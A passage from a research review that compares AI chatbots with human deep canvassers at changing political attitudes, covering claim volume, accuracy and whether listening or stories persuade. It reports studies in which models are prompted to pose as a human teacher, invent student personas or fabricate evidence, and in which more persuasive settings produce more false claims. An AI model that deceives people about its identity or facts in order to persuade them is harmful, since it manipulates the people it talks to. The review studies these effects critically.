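| Professional fundraising canvassers | 6.9 pp | 5.9 pp |

The AI's lead held on all ten policies. Of the participants who initially opposed the position, 48 percent supported it after talking with the AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking with people from the various groups. In a further experiment, the AI raised more money for charity than the canvassers did.

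This comparison is less relevant to deep canvassing than the word "canvasser" suggests. Fundraisers learn to get donations from strangers, which is a different skill from drawing out voters' memories and leaving them to reflect. These fundraisers were also typing, and the policies they discussed had been picked by debaters who expected to argue them well. The AI's 5.9-point lead over them is good evidence that AI argues better in writing than experienced persuaders do. It doesn't show how the AI would compare with a trained deep canvasser discussing prejudice on a doorstep.

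In 71 percent of conversations with humans, the persuader reported relying more on stories, the partner's values, or open questions and reflective listening than on facts. These conversations were no more persuasive than the fact-led ones, and they were 6.0 points less persuasive than conversations with the AI.

This finding counts against the idea that any warm, attentive conversation will outperform an argument. But the persuaders chose their own approach and described it themselves afterwards. Someone facing a stubborn partner may have given up on facts and started asking questions, which would make questions look less effective than they are. The finding also combines several techniques, and a fundraiser who reports listening may not have done what a canvasser with two months' preparation does.

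### Slowing the AI down

The AI's replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while its human opponents took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply.

Hackenburg and colleagues tested whether this was the source of the AI's lead by limiting one group of AI conversations to human length and speed. They told the models to write about 51 words per reply, adjusted that target daily because the models kept missing it, and delayed each reply by about a minute and a half. They compared this restricted AI with 43 of the debaters, who had returned after eight hours of coaching. A coaching tool had let the debaters question the AI that beat them, see how much each of their conversations had changed the other person's view, and read what the AI would have written in their place.

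After coaching, the debaters' persuasiveness rose by 1.0 point, which chance could explain, and the unrestricted AI stayed 4.1 points ahead. But when the AI had to write short messages slowly, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, with a difference of 0.0 points (interval −1.7 to +1.6).

The limits also cut the number of claims per conversation from about 37 to about 12. Participants' ratings of how strong the AI's arguments were and how much they had learned each fell by about 12 points out of 100, while their sense of being understood fell by about 7. Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that the AI's advantage comes from the volume of information it can deliver. They also report that across 13 groups of human and AI conversations, the average number of claims explained 89 percent of the differences in persuasion.

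This is stronger evidence than the comparison of instructions, because the researchers imposed the limits themselves and the models kept the same strategy. It still doesn't isolate the effect of facts, because participants in the slower conversations read fewer words, waited longer, enjoyed the exchange less and felt less understood. The researchers tested only one restricted version of the AI, so they could not separate the effect of shorter messages from that of the delay.

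The debaters' results are also hard to explain by the number of claims alone. Coaching raised their claims by 54 percent, or about 1.6 per conversation, from roughly 3 to between 4 and 5. The slowed AI made about 12 and was no more persuasive. Either extra claims bring diminishing returns, or the debaters made up for having fewer facts in some other way. A statistical adjustment for the number of claims gives a similar hint. With all the conversations included, people were 1.4 points more persuasive than AI at the same number of claims, a difference that narrowly misses the usual threshold for significance.

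A competing explanation is that AI sounds more certain than people do. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025), Claude 3.5 Sonnet and paid human persuaders tried to steer people towards particular answers in a quiz. People chose the promoted answer 67.5 percent of the time when Claude was the persuader and 59.9 percent of the time when a human was. Liu and colleagues suggest that Claude expressed greater conviction.

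Hackenburg and colleagues checked for this in their conversations and found little support for it. Their AI used fewer emphatic words and fewer hedges, such as "perhaps", than the human persuaders did, and adjusting for both did not reduce its lead. Confidence may matter more in a quiz, where someone who doesn't know the answer has to decide whether to trust a stranger who seems to know it.

### Facts against conspiracy theories

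Conspiracy theories ought to be a hard case for the information view, because many psychologists have held that believing in them meets a psychological need and that contrary evidence therefore has little effect. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, suspected that the evidence believers had been shown was not good enough, or did not address each person's own reasons for believing.

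In their experiments, 2,190 believers described a theory they found convincing and explained why. GPT-4 Turbo then argued against it, responding to the evidence each person had given. Belief fell by about 20 percent, and the reduction lasted at least two months. Pennycook, who also worked on the AI deep canvass about immigrants, told MIT Sloan that "evidence matters much more than we thought it did", as long as it relates to what people believe.

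A patient, polite manner could have produced the same result. To test this, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) changed one feature of the conversation at a time in *Just the Facts*. In the first of two experiments, 1,290 people who believed a conspiracy theory talked with a GPT-4 model, and the standard conversation lowered confidence in the theory by 10.9 points out of 100.

Most of the changes made no clear difference. Belief fell by 11.6 points when the researchers told the model to inform people rather than persuade them, by 11.9 when they presented the conversation to participants as a debate, and by 9.1 when they warned participants that the AI would try to change their minds. The effect shrank sharply only when they told the model to persuade without evidence, counterarguments or reasoning. Belief then fell by 3.8 points, even though the model told many more stories and made more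 appeals to empathy than the standard version.

In the second experiment, some participants received a single message from GPT-5.2, tailored to their reasons, instead of a conversation. The message produced an estimated 79 percent of the conversation's effect, so a model can deliver most of the benefit without any back-and-forth. Participants who chatted about an unrelated subject had also explained their theory and their reasons beforehand, but they moved by only 1.4 points. Being asked for one's view therefore does little by itself.

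These experiments come closer to isolating evidence as a cause than any of the political ones, but they have limits. In the first experiment, the researchers could reliably detect only differences of at least 6 or 7 points, so they could have missed a 2- or 3-point effect of rapport. The debate condition changed how participants saw the conversation but did not make the model less courteous. The version without facts was hardly a fair test of good listening, because its instructions forbade reasoning and did not call for the kind of questions a canvasser asks.

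One result also complicates the idea that more claims mean more persuasion. When the researchers asked the model for shorter replies, it wrote half as many words and made about 18 claims per conversation instead of 26. Belief still fell by 13.8 points, at least as much as in the standard conversation. If each claim had moved belief by 0.30 points, as it did for policy opinions, the shorter replies would have reduced belief by about 2.5 points less. Good answers may be enough for a person who believes a theory for two or three specific reasons, if they address those reasons. Costello and colleagues accordingly emphasize relevant, well-reasoned evidence, while Hackenburg and colleagues emphasize the volume of information.

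The source's identity seems to matter less. ScienceUpFirst's *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* summarises an experiment with nearly 1,000 people in which AI messages reduced mistaken beliefs whether or not participants thought a person had written them.

But prejudice is often a feeling about a group, which evidence can't disprove the way it can disprove a conspiracy theory's claim about what happened. The two do overlap. Rabb, Levontin and colleagues found in *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories* that a short conversation with an AI weakened beliefs that have been central to anti-Jewish prejudice for centuries. This is encouraging for the view that facts can reduce prejudice, but a person can stop believing in a secret plot and still dislike the people they blamed for it.

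### More persuasive, less accurate

If a model persuades by making many claims, it matters whether the claims are true. Hackenburg and colleagues used a version of GPT-4o with web search to check more than 466,000 claims from the experiments with eight instructions, and it rated 81 percent as accurate. But the settings that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate.

The drop in accuracy is clearest under the information instruction. With the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, 62 percent of claims were accurate under that instruction, compared with 78 percent under the others. For Grok 3, the figures were 45 and 73 percent. Accuracy fell much less for the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, from 90 to 84 percent, but that version was also less persuasive than its successor. When the researchers picked out the most persuasive combinations of model, training and instruction, the effect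 reached 15.9 points and 30 percent of the claims were inaccurate, compared with an average of 16 percent across all settings.

Inaccurate claims may not make AI more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues told one model, Llama 3.1 405B, to invent evidence whenever that would help, and it became no more persuasive. They take this to mean that inaccuracy is a by-product of producing so many claims. This is weak evidence, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. A comparison across all the settings provides stronger evidence, since additional inaccurate claims did not predict more persuasion after accounting for the total number of claims.

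Accuracy can improve without making a model less persuasive. When the researchers trained Llama models to imitate the most successful earlier conversations, the share of accurate claims rose by 4.9 points and persuasiveness stayed about the same. When they instead had a second model pick the reply it predicted would be most persuasive, persuasiveness rose by 2.3 points and accuracy fell by 2.2 points.

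The canvassing models made only one or two checkable claims, so a conversation built on listening has fewer facts to get wrong. But an invented anecdote about an unnamed person can still mislead someone, and a fact-checker has no way to check it.

Participants were poor at detecting false claims. In the contest between AI and human persuaders, Hackenburg and colleagues asked participants whether their partner had lied or made things up. Their answers were almost unrelated to the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate (r = 0.05). Participants who read more false claims felt they had learned more, as did those who read more true claims.

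## The case that a human listener matters

Most people in those experiments were weighing arguments, and an argument's soundness doesn't depend on who types it. A voter who tells a canvasser about a time they needed compassion may care much more about who is listening. If so, a chatbot could follow the canvasser's script exactly and still fail to change the voter's attitude, because the voter is moved partly by the fact that a person came to the door.

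### What a person could add

The simplest version of this argument is about effort. The Association for Psychological Science's *Seeking Empathy in the Age of AI* explains that people may value empathy partly because it takes the other person's time, attention and emotional energy. A canvasser who stays to listen could have gone on to the next house, whereas a chatbot gives up nothing by staying and would give the same attention to anyone.

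Acceptance may work in a similar way. A canvasser could easily take offence at a hostile remark about immigrants, particularly if the canvasser is an immigrant, so the voter learns something when the canvasser stays friendly. Voters learn very little from a chatbot's friendliness, because many chatbots agree with almost everybody.

The canvasser's story is also testimony. If a canvasser describes what happened to a friend, the voter has some evidence that such things happen, and can dismiss it only by deciding that the canvasser is lying or mistaken. A model's story about an unnamed student doesn't provide that evidence, because the model can write such a story whether or not anything like it happened.

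Finally, voters may take a canvasser's view more seriously because disagreeing with someone on your doorstep is more awkward than closing a chat window. But if people resist persuasion because they hate to be seen giving way, they should find it easier to give way to a machine, which cannot think less of them. So it isn't clear from the theory whether a machine that cannot judge is a better listener than a person who chooses not to.

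### The same reply from a person or a machine

Psychologists have tested part of this argument by changing who people think they are talking to. In *AI can help people feel heard*, Yin, Jia and Wakslak (2024) asked people to describe a difficult situation, then gave them a reply written by either an AI or an untrained person. Separately, the researchers varied whether they told people that an AI or a person had written it.

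The AI's replies made people feel more heard than the human ones did, but people felt less heard when they believed a reply came from AI. In a 2024 USC news release, Wakslak says the two effects were similar in size and essentially cancelled each other out. When the labels were accurate, participants felt equally heard by both (Ovsyannikova, de Mello and Inzlicht, 2025, *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*). An AI that discloses what it is can therefore do as well as an untrained stranger, though matching a trained canvasser should be harder.

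In *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy*, Rubin, Li and colleagues (2025) isolated the effect of believing that a reply came from a person. Across nine studies with 6,282 participants, people described an emotional situation and read a reply written by an AI. Those who thought a person had written it found it more empathic and supportive than those who thought an AI had, and they reported more positive feelings and fewer negative ones. Participants also gave lower ratings when they suspected, without prompting, that the supposed human writer had used AI. Believing that the reply came from a person made the most difference when the reply expressed shared feeling and care.

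The penalty is moderate. In the first of the nine studies, which had 725 participants, the human label raised perceived empathy by *d* = 0.34. *Replication of Study 1a by Rubin et al. (2025, Nature Human Behaviour)* (Zhao, 2025), a class project at Stanford, repeated that study with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash in place of GPT-4. It found a difference of 0.47 among the 272 participants analyzed, but the sample is too small to show that the penalty has grown. Even participants who knew that an AI had replied rated its empathy above 8 out of 10 on average. The AI label lowered participants' ratings of how much the writer shared their feelings and cared about them, but it made no clear difference to how well they felt understood.

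Disclosing that a canvassing chatbot is an AI may weaken its effect only slightly if voters mainly need to feel understood, but may weaken it more if they need to feel that the listener cares.

### Invented lives

*AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions* (Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues, 2026) reports a study that comes closer to the exchange of stories. In 2024, the researchers had 492 students in Germany spend about 15 minutes exchanging written answers to a series of questions with a partner. Real students had written some of the partner's answers in advance, and Google's PaLM 2 had generated the others after the researchers prompted it to invent six student characters and answer as them.

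When the questions were personal and participants believed their partner was human, they felt closer to the invented students than to the real ones, with averages of 4.48 and 3.85 on a scale that shows closeness as overlapping circles. The invented students used more words about themselves, their emotions and their relationships, and participants felt closer to partners who did so.

A story doesn't have to be true to bring people closer, as long as the listener thinks that somebody lived it. This supports the claim that a human source matters, but an AI that lies about being human also gets the advantage.

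Telling participants that their partner was an AI reduced average closeness from 4.17 to 3.72, whether the answers came from PaLM 2 or from students. Closeness still rose during the conversation. But participants also wrote shorter answers when they thought they were writing to an AI. This could be a more serious problem for deep canvassing or motivational interviewing than the drop in closeness, because a voter who types half a sentence about their own experience has little to reflect on.

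### Choosing a person, feeling heard by a machine

People can feel at least as heard by an AI as by a human, even when they know it is an AI. In *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026) ran four studies in which participants chose whether to get a reply from a human or from GPT-4o, then received the reply they chose. They chose the human 57 to 62 percent of the time, yet they rated the AI's replies as more empathic and said those replies made them feel more heard.

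The AI's lead depended on who wrote the human replies. Against undergraduate research assistants, it led by 0.84 points on a seven-point scale of feeling heard. Against a selected set of good human replies, some of them from trained crisis responders, it led by only 0.21. In the last study, 148 people described situations from their own lives, and the AI led online workers by 0.26. However, participants chose each time whether the AI or a person would reply, so they may have sent the AI the kinds of problem they expected it to handle well.

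Wenger and colleagues also asked participants how much effort had gone into each reply. People felt more heard when they thought the writer had made an effort, and in two of the studies this relationship was clearly stronger for human writers, as one would expect if people value attention because it takes effort. But participants thought the AI had made more effort than the humans. Wenger and colleagues suggest that some may have answered as if the AI were a person. Either way, people seem to respond to signs of effort in the text, and a language model can produce those signs without making an effort.

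Some evidence also suggests that talking helps the speaker regardless of who is listening. Ovsyannikova and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which people disclosed their feelings in a 25-minute conversation. The participants benefited emotionally whether they believed their partner was a person or an AI.

All of these studies measured how people felt about a reply or a partner, not whether they changed their mind about a policy or a group. Someone can feel understood and still keep the same opinion.

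### Claude and "Nicole"

*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, by Zhongren Chen, Joshua Kalla and colleagues, reports the most direct test of whether the AI label makes a canvassing-style conversation less persuasive. In December 2024 the team randomly assigned 5,198 online participants to one of four groups.

Two groups chatted with Claude 3.5 Sonnet about whether undocumented immigrants should pay the lower tuition fees that state colleges charge local residents. The model introduced itself to one group as Claude, an AI assistant, and to the other as Nicole, a teacher in El Paso, Texas. A third group watched a three-minute video in which a real teacher talked about undocumented students who did well at school but could not afford college. The control group watched an unrelated video.

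The two chatbot prompts were otherwise almost identical and drew heavily on materials used to train canvassers in earlier experiments. They told Claude to keep each reply under 60 words, ask what the participant thought, name the participant's emotions and make itself vulnerable. They also listed three common objections and explained how to rebut them.

Both versions worked equally well. Together, the chatbots raised average support for help with immigrants' college costs by 0.36 points on a five-point scale, compared with the control group. Nicole and the openly artificial Claude differed by 0.00 points, with a 95 percent interval of plus or minus about 0.065. A human identity might therefore have added up to about a fifth of the chatbot's effect, but probably not more. The two versions also did equally well in a follow-up survey five weeks later.

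This is the best evidence against the idea that a persuader has to seem human. It fits the finding that AI messages reduced mistaken beliefs whether or not people thought a person had written them. Dropout can't explain much of the result, unlike in Crabtree and colleagues' study of GPT-4o, because at most 2.3 percent of any group left before the first set of outcome questions.

It is less clear that participants believed Nicole was human. Chen, Kalla and colleagues do not report checking this. The opening message in their appendix starts with the words "AI Assistant", before Nicole gives her name. That may be a label in the code that participants never saw, but anyone who did see it would have had good reason to doubt that she was human. If most participants guessed that Nicole was a machine, the experiment compared two groups who both thought they were talking to a machine.

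The conversations also contained a lot of argument. In the example Chen and colleagues print, a participant says that education should go first to residents who have contributed to the community. Claude calls this a fair point and asks why the participant thinks these students haven't contributed. In the same message, it adds that many of them grew up locally and that their families often pay taxes. The typical participant typed fewer than 100 words in total. If most of the persuasion came from the rebuttals, feeling that someone cared about them would make little difference to participants' attitudes.

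### Why a video is not a conversation

The teacher's video raised support by 0.35 points, almost exactly as much as the chatbots did. Chen and colleagues conclude that AI chatbots can be as persuasive as human persuaders. The comparison is fair for a campaign deciding between a chatbot and an advertisement. It also sets a high bar for the chatbots, since the team chose the video because it had worked very well in an earlier experiment.

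But the teacher in the video never hears what the viewer thinks. He has lived his story and the viewer can see his face, but he hasn't visited the viewer and can't accept or reject them. The result shows that a conversation with an AI can match a person's story, but not how the AI would compare with a person who listens.

A second experiment, in March 2025, used the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet and replaced the long video with real campaign advertisements of 30 to 60 seconds. It had 5,267 participants and covered three issues. The table shows how far each treatment moved opinion towards the position it promoted, in points on a five-point scale.

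| Issue | Chatbot | Video of a person |
|---|---|---|
| Immigrants' tuition, first experiment | 0.36 | 0.35 |
| Immigrants' tuition, second experiment | 0.48 | 0.51 |
| Against a $15 minimum wage | 0.43 | 0.40 |
| Transgender people's use of restrooms | 0.21 | 0.35 |

The exception is transgender people's use of restrooms, the issue closest to the original canvassing campaigns, on which a one-minute advertisement clearly beat the chatbot. More people dropped out of the chat (2.9 percent) than the advertisement (0.3 percent), which probably made the chatbot look more effective than it was.

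Seeing a person may matter more when the issue is how to treat a group of people than when it is wages. That would fit the success of the restaurant video canvassers showed on their phones. But the advertisement and the chat differed in much more than the presence of a person, and one result out of three may be due more to a particularly good advertisement.

The chatbot's stories in the second experiment may not have helped either. The immigration prompt gave Claude first-person stories to tell, including one about a neighbour's son who had to work in construction instead of studying engineering. A participant who realised that an AI has no neighbours could reasonably have discounted everything else it said.

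### A small loss would still matter

The label may make people feel less heard and therefore less persuadable, and the experiment with Nicole may have been too small to show it. If feeling one standard deviation more heard moved someone's attitude by 0.2 standard deviations, a label that made people feel 0.34 standard deviations less heard would reduce the effect on attitudes by about 0.07 standard deviations. The 0.2 figure is invented and may well be too high.

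A loss of that size is hard to detect in a chat full of rebuttals. It would be very large for a canvasser, because Kalla and Broockman's full conversations had effects of only 0.04 to 0.08 among everyone who answered. The same penalty could therefore matter little for an AI that argues but wipe out most of the effect of one that mainly listens.

### A warning about political bias

People's beliefs about a chatbot can affect how much it persuades them. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, showed this with 2,144 Americans in December 2025 and January 2026. Each participant held at least one economic view that most academic economists reject, such as that rent control increases the supply of affordable housing. GPT-4.1 tried to talk them out of it in three rounds of conversation.

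Before the chat, some participants read a warning that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the party they opposed. A stronger version added facts about Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. Republicans read about Altman's donations to Democrats and saw a photograph of Altman with Nancy Pelosi. Democrats read about a $1 million donation to Donald Trump's inaugural fund and saw a photograph of Altman with Trump.

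Without a warning, agreement with the mistaken view fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. After the stronger warning it fell by 0.86 points, so that warning reduced the chatbot's effect by 28 percent (interval 16 to 40 percent). The milder warning reduced it by 23 percent. Among people who started out strongly convinced, 34 percent completely reversed their view without a warning, and 22 percent after the stronger one.

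The transcripts suggest that this happened because the stronger warning made participants defensive. They wrote more than the control group and argued back more, so they had not lost interest in the chat. Canvassers try to prevent this reaction by listening without judgment, but here a few sentences about the chatbot's politics were enough to provoke it.

A more general warning seems to have less effect. Telling conspiracy believers that an AI would try to change their minds made no clear difference. People may tolerate a persuader with a goal more easily than one they think belongs to the other side.

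None of this shows that a person would have done better. Everyone in DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment knew they were talking to ChatGPT, and the warning was about its politics. Voters can also guess a canvasser's politics, and may discount what the canvasser says for the same reason. But a canvasser can win over a suspicious voter in person. All copies of a chatbot share a reputation, so one news story about its maker could make it less persuasive in millions of conversations at once.

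### The experiment that would settle it

None of these studies randomly assigned people to have the same deep canvassing conversation with either a human or an AI and then followed both groups. The contest between AI and expert persuaders came closest, but there the AI led with facts and participants did not know whether their partner was human.

A good trial would compare trained canvassers with a model using the same script, including the question about compassion. Both would have to use the same channel, either text or telephone, or the channel could explain any difference. The trial would also need to vary who participants thought they were talking to, as Yin and colleagues did, since an AI might do worse because its responses are worse or because people know it is an AI. If the researchers asked participants both how heard they felt and what they thought of the policy, they could check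 whether the two changed together.

The obstacle is the number of people needed. Suppose that the human conversation has an effect of 0.08 and the AI's is half as large. A simple comparison would need about 9,800 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference. The human conversations alone would take nearly 2,000 volunteer shifts. If answers to a survey beforehand predicted three quarters of the variation in people's later answers, about 2,450 per group would be enough, which a large canvassing organisation could manage.

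## Is it the listening or the story that changes minds?

A trial of canvassers against an AI would show whether the AI can match them, but not which part of the conversation it has to get right. If voters change their minds because someone listens without judging, the AI has to make people feel accepted, and telling them it is an AI may make that harder. If they change their minds because they hear what happened to an immigrant, the AI only has to pass on a good story. If they change their minds because they remember a hard time of their own, the AI has to get them to remember one while they type.

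Listening and stories could each plausibly help change minds. Kalla and Broockman explain that people argue back less against a story than against a claim. Someone who hears that immigrants are a small share of the population can reply that they still compete for jobs. An account of one person's life has no obvious reply, and the person hearing it may become absorbed in it. Nonjudgmental listening is supposed to make it easier for the person being heard to change their mind. A deep canvass combines both, so researchers have had to separate them to learn which one matters.

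### Arguments without the stories

Kalla and Broockman began doing this during the 2018 immigration campaign. They randomly assigned 7,870 people who had answered an apparently unrelated survey to one of three groups, and canvassers reached 2,374 of them at their doors. The first group got the full conversation. The second got a shorter version without the stories, in which canvassers still asked for the voter's opinion, corrected misconceptions and made their arguments. The third, a placebo group, got about a minute of conversation on another topic, such as housing.

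The short conversation resembles an ordinary political canvass, and its effect was so small (*d* = 0.02) that chance could explain it. The full conversation had an effect of 0.08 among everyone who answered the door, averaged over three surveys, the last about four and a half months after the visit. On average, people in the full-conversation group strongly supported 33 percent of the pro-immigrant policies they rated, compared with 29 percent in the placebo group. Canvassers achieved this in the run-up to the midterm elections, while President Trump was repeatedly warning voters about a caravan of migrants.

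The full conversation also did better than the short one when the two were compared directly, by 0.06. On policy, it was still ahead by 0.07 in the last survey. On prejudice, its lead shrank from 0.06 in the first survey to 0.03 in both later ones, which is too small to distinguish from zero. The lasting advantage over plain argument is clearer for policy than for prejudice.

The result doesn't show that stories change minds and arguments don't, because the short conversation differed from the longer one in several ways. It left out both the canvasser's story about an immigrant and the compassion question. Without that question, voters weren't telling stories either, so canvassers had much less to listen to. The short conversation also lasted 5 minutes on average instead of 11. Any of these differences, or a combination of them, could explain the result.

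No group heard stories without arguments, either. The stories may have changed attitudes directly, or they may have made voters more willing to accept the arguments that followed.

Kalla and Broockman considered the difference in length. They could have filled the missing six minutes with more arguments, but then a poor result might only have meant that those arguments were bad. They also point out that, in their next experiment, a longer conversation worked no better than a shorter one. This is some reassurance, but both conversations included a story and their lengths differed by less than three minutes. They acknowledge that their experiments can't isolate a particular mechanism.

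### Hearing a story or recalling one

In *Durably reducing transphobia*, their paper on the Miami experiment, Broockman and Kalla emphasized perspective-taking. If that explanation is right, the attitude change depends on voters remembering a time when they were judged themselves, and a conversation that doesn't prompt such a memory should fail.

In 2016, canvassers in Atlanta, Cleveland, Jacksonville and Scottsdale reached 1,858 people, including a placebo group with whom they talked about banning plastic bags. Conversations that included the restaurant video reduced prejudice whether or not canvassers also asked voters to recall an experience of their own. This gave the researchers reason to doubt that recalling an experience was what changed minds.

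In a third experiment, canvassers phoned people in the same four areas whom nobody had reached in person. They reached 2,637 of them, and the calls about transgender people averaged 6.6 minutes. Canvassers showed no video this time, so the stories came from the canvasser and the voter. Among everyone who identified themselves on the phone, the effect was 0.04, half the doorstep figure. Most of that difference arose because more people hung up before giving an opinion.

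The table shows the effects at each follow-up, in standard deviations, among everyone who identified themselves at the door or on the phone. Positive numbers mean more support for inclusive policies or less prejudice.

| Conversation | Outcome | About a week | One month | Three to six months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immigration, full conversation | Policy | 0.11 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| | Prejudice | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
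| Transgender people, video and personal stories | Policy | 0.09 | 0.07 | – |
| | Prejudice | 0.09 | 0.09 | – |
| Transgender people, video only | Policy | 0.07 | 0.05 | – |
| | Prejudice | 0.10 | 0.07 | – |
| Transgender people, by telephone | Policy | 0.03 | 0.03 | – |
| | Prejudice | 0.05 | 0.06 | – |

The telephone results for policy are the weakest. Neither is statistically significant by itself, and their average is barely significant. In both experiments about transgender people, the researchers showed everyone an opposing advertisement halfway through the follow-up surveys. The effects were about the same on the questions after it.

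Kalla and Broockman (2023), in *Which Narrative Strategies Durably Reduce Prejudice?*, then tested the kinds of story separately, in three field studies and a survey experiment. They distinguished three things that a canvasser's script might ask of a voter:

| Strategy | What the voter does | What the field studies found |
|---|---|---|
| Analogic perspective-taking | Recalls a similar experience of their own, such as needing compassion | Leaving out the prompt did not weaken the effect |
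| Vicarious perspective-giving | Tells a story on behalf of someone else, such as an immigrant they know | Leaving out the prompt did not weaken the effect |
| Perspective-getting | Hears about the experience of someone in the group | Worked without the other two, and the effect lasted |

The survey experiment also supported perspective-getting, and Kalla and Broockman concluded that it works through several mechanisms at once.

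This result is awkward for practitioners who rely on the compassion question, but it doesn't prove that the question is useless. It shows that the conversation works as well without the question, which might still have an effect if it were the only technique used. Talking about their own lives may also keep people at the door long enough to hear the canvasser's story.

The result is encouraging for conversational AI, though, because people who chat with a model often type very little about themselves. It also fits the transcripts of the AI deep canvass about immigrants, where exchanges in which the AI supplied the story best predicted attitude change.

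But Kalla and Broockman varied the stories in these studies, not the listening. In the video experiment, canvassers discussed the woman's story without judging in both versions of the conversation, so a story might still change minds only when a good listener tells it.

### Changing one without the other

Two years later, Kalla and Broockman tested this with Erik Santoro and Roni Porat. In *Listen for a change?* (Santoro et al., 2025), professional canvassers held video conversations of about ten minutes with 1,485 Americans. They discussed whether unauthorized immigrants should pay the lower in-state tuition fees, according to Neuroscience News' *Listening Builds Trust, But Stories Change Minds*.

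The researchers made two separate random choices for each conversation. One decided whether the canvasser would tell a persuasive story about an undocumented immigrant. The other decided whether the canvasser would practise high-quality listening while the participant gave their opinion. This produced four kinds of conversation:

| | Story about an immigrant | No story |
|---|---|---|
| **High-quality listening** | Both | Listening only |
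| **No high-quality listening** | Story only | Neither |

Comparing the cells in a row gives the effect of the story, and comparing the cells in a column gives the effect of the listening. To see whether listening makes a story more persuasive, the researchers can compare the story's effect in the top row with its effect in the bottom row.

Suppose, for illustration, that support for lower fees averages 50 out of 100 with neither listening nor a story, and 56 with the story only, so the story adds 6 points. If listening opens people up to stories, the story should add more in the top row, where people are also listened to, perhaps raising support from 50 to 60. If listening makes no difference to persuasion, the story should raise support from 50 to 56 in that row too.

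The story reduced prejudice and changed policy opinions, both immediately and five weeks later, and it worked just as well without high-quality listening.

Participants thought better of canvassers who listened well, and they thought more deeply about the conversation. They were also less defensive, according to the university's account of the study, as republished by Neuroscience News. The early steps in the theory therefore took place, but the less defensive participants were no easier to persuade.

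One possible reason is that thinking more about a subject can prompt objections as well as sympathy. Another is that a canvasser who responds warmly to a hostile opinion may seem to be confirming it. We can't tell from the experiment whether either is true.

The finding is more convincing because two of the researchers had earlier argued for combining stories with nonjudgmental listening. Santoro and colleagues also describe the experiment as well powered, meaning it had enough participants to detect the effects they were looking for. Even so, it would be hard to rule out a small benefit from listening.

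If the 1,485 participants were spread evenly over the four groups, the difference between the story's two effects would have a standard error of roughly 4/√1,485, or 0.10 standard deviations, and a 95 percent interval of about ±0.20. If answers to an earlier survey predicted three quarters of the variation in people's later answers, the interval would narrow to ±0.10. For comparison, the full doorstep conversation about immigrants had an effect of 0.12 standard deviations among voters who at least gave their first opinion. The experiment is good evidence that a story can persuade without a good listener, but listening might still add a few hundredths of a standard deviation.

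The setting may also matter. These participants had agreed to a video conversation, whereas a canvasser has to persuade a stranger to keep talking. Listening could help the canvasser by keeping the voter at the door long enough to hear the story, even if it doesn't make the story more convincing.

The result also helps to explain how the teacher's video about college fees could persuade people as well as Claude did without any listening.

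### Listening without trying to persuade

Experiments by Guy Itzchakov, a psychologist at the University of Haifa, and several groups of colleagues seem to support the opposite conclusion. In these experiments, attitudes change even though the listener doesn't try to change them.

*Listening to understand* (Itzchakov, Weinstein and colleagues, 2024) reports three experiments with live conversations on Zoom. Participants in Israel first read about an issue and wrote a short essay giving their view. Later they talked about it for ten minutes with a research assistant who claimed at the start to hold the opposite view but presented no counterarguments. With some participants, the assistant kept eye contact, summarised what they had said and showed interest. With others, the assistant gave little feedback and appeared distracted at least once.

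One of the experiments, with 195 participants, was about Covid vaccination cards. Before and after the conversation, people rated their view of the cards from 1 to 9, and the researchers measured how far each rating was from the midpoint of 5. That distance shrank by 0.37 points among people with a good listener. It grew by 0.15 points among those with a more distracted listener, a change that could be due to chance.

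This is a real change in attitudes, but not the one a canvasser wants. Suppose one person moves from 1 to 2 and another from 9 to 8. Both have become less extreme, but the average is still 5. A campaign that listened to a mixed crowd this way would reduce its supporters' enthusiasm along with its opponents' hostility.

Itzchakov and colleagues also report that good listening did not change whether people favoured the cards. But their comparison is a weak test of this because it combines the ratings from before and after the conversation. A direct test would compare how much the two groups' ratings changed.

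When nearly everyone starts on the same side, as is often true of prejudice, becoming less extreme moves them in the same direction. Itzchakov, Weinstein and colleagues (2020), in *Can high quality listening predict lower speakers' prejudiced attitudes?*, examined conversations in which people discussed their own prejudices. Those with a good listener reported less prejudice than those with a mediocre one, and the researchers attributed this to self-insight, a better understanding of how one relates to the subject. This looks like the kind of conversation in which an AI that only listens would have the best chance of changing attitudes.

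But a later set of experiments found no such change on party politics. In *Harmony in political discourse?* (Itzchakov, Navon and colleagues, 2025), 379 people recalled a conversation with a supporter of the opposing party, 269 read about one and imagined themselves in it, and 741 watched a video of a listener and imagined talking to that person. In each case, good listening made people more open to their opponents but did not change their political attitudes. None of these people had a live conversation, so the experiments may understate what listening can do. Still, the result resembles that of the earlier video conversations, in which defensiveness fell but the story became no more persuasive.

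The settings differ in another way that bears on AI. Researchers who study listening by itself usually leave out any persuasive message, while canvassers always have one, as DeMarree, Chang and colleagues note in their review, *Listening and attitude change* (2023). They suggest that people who notice the listener wants something may treat good listening as a tactic, which would make them more guarded. They even question whether someone who intends to persuade can listen this well, since a persuader doesn't accept the speaker unconditionally. Miller and Rollnick likewise distinguish motivational interviewing from persuasion.

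*Attitudes in an interpersonal context* describes the benefit of nonjudgmental listening as psychological safety. People who feel safe with a listener become less anxious and less defensive, and more willing to examine their own views.

In the video conversations, the story was no more persuasive after good listening. This is some evidence against a natural way to reconcile the two lines of research, which is that listening makes an attitude easier to change and a story then moves it in one direction. The conversations tested that combination only roughly, and people may need longer than ten minutes to become more open, or may need to believe that the listener has no agenda. So far, the evidence that listening moves people towards a particular position comes mainly from conversations about prejudice in which nobody was campaigning.

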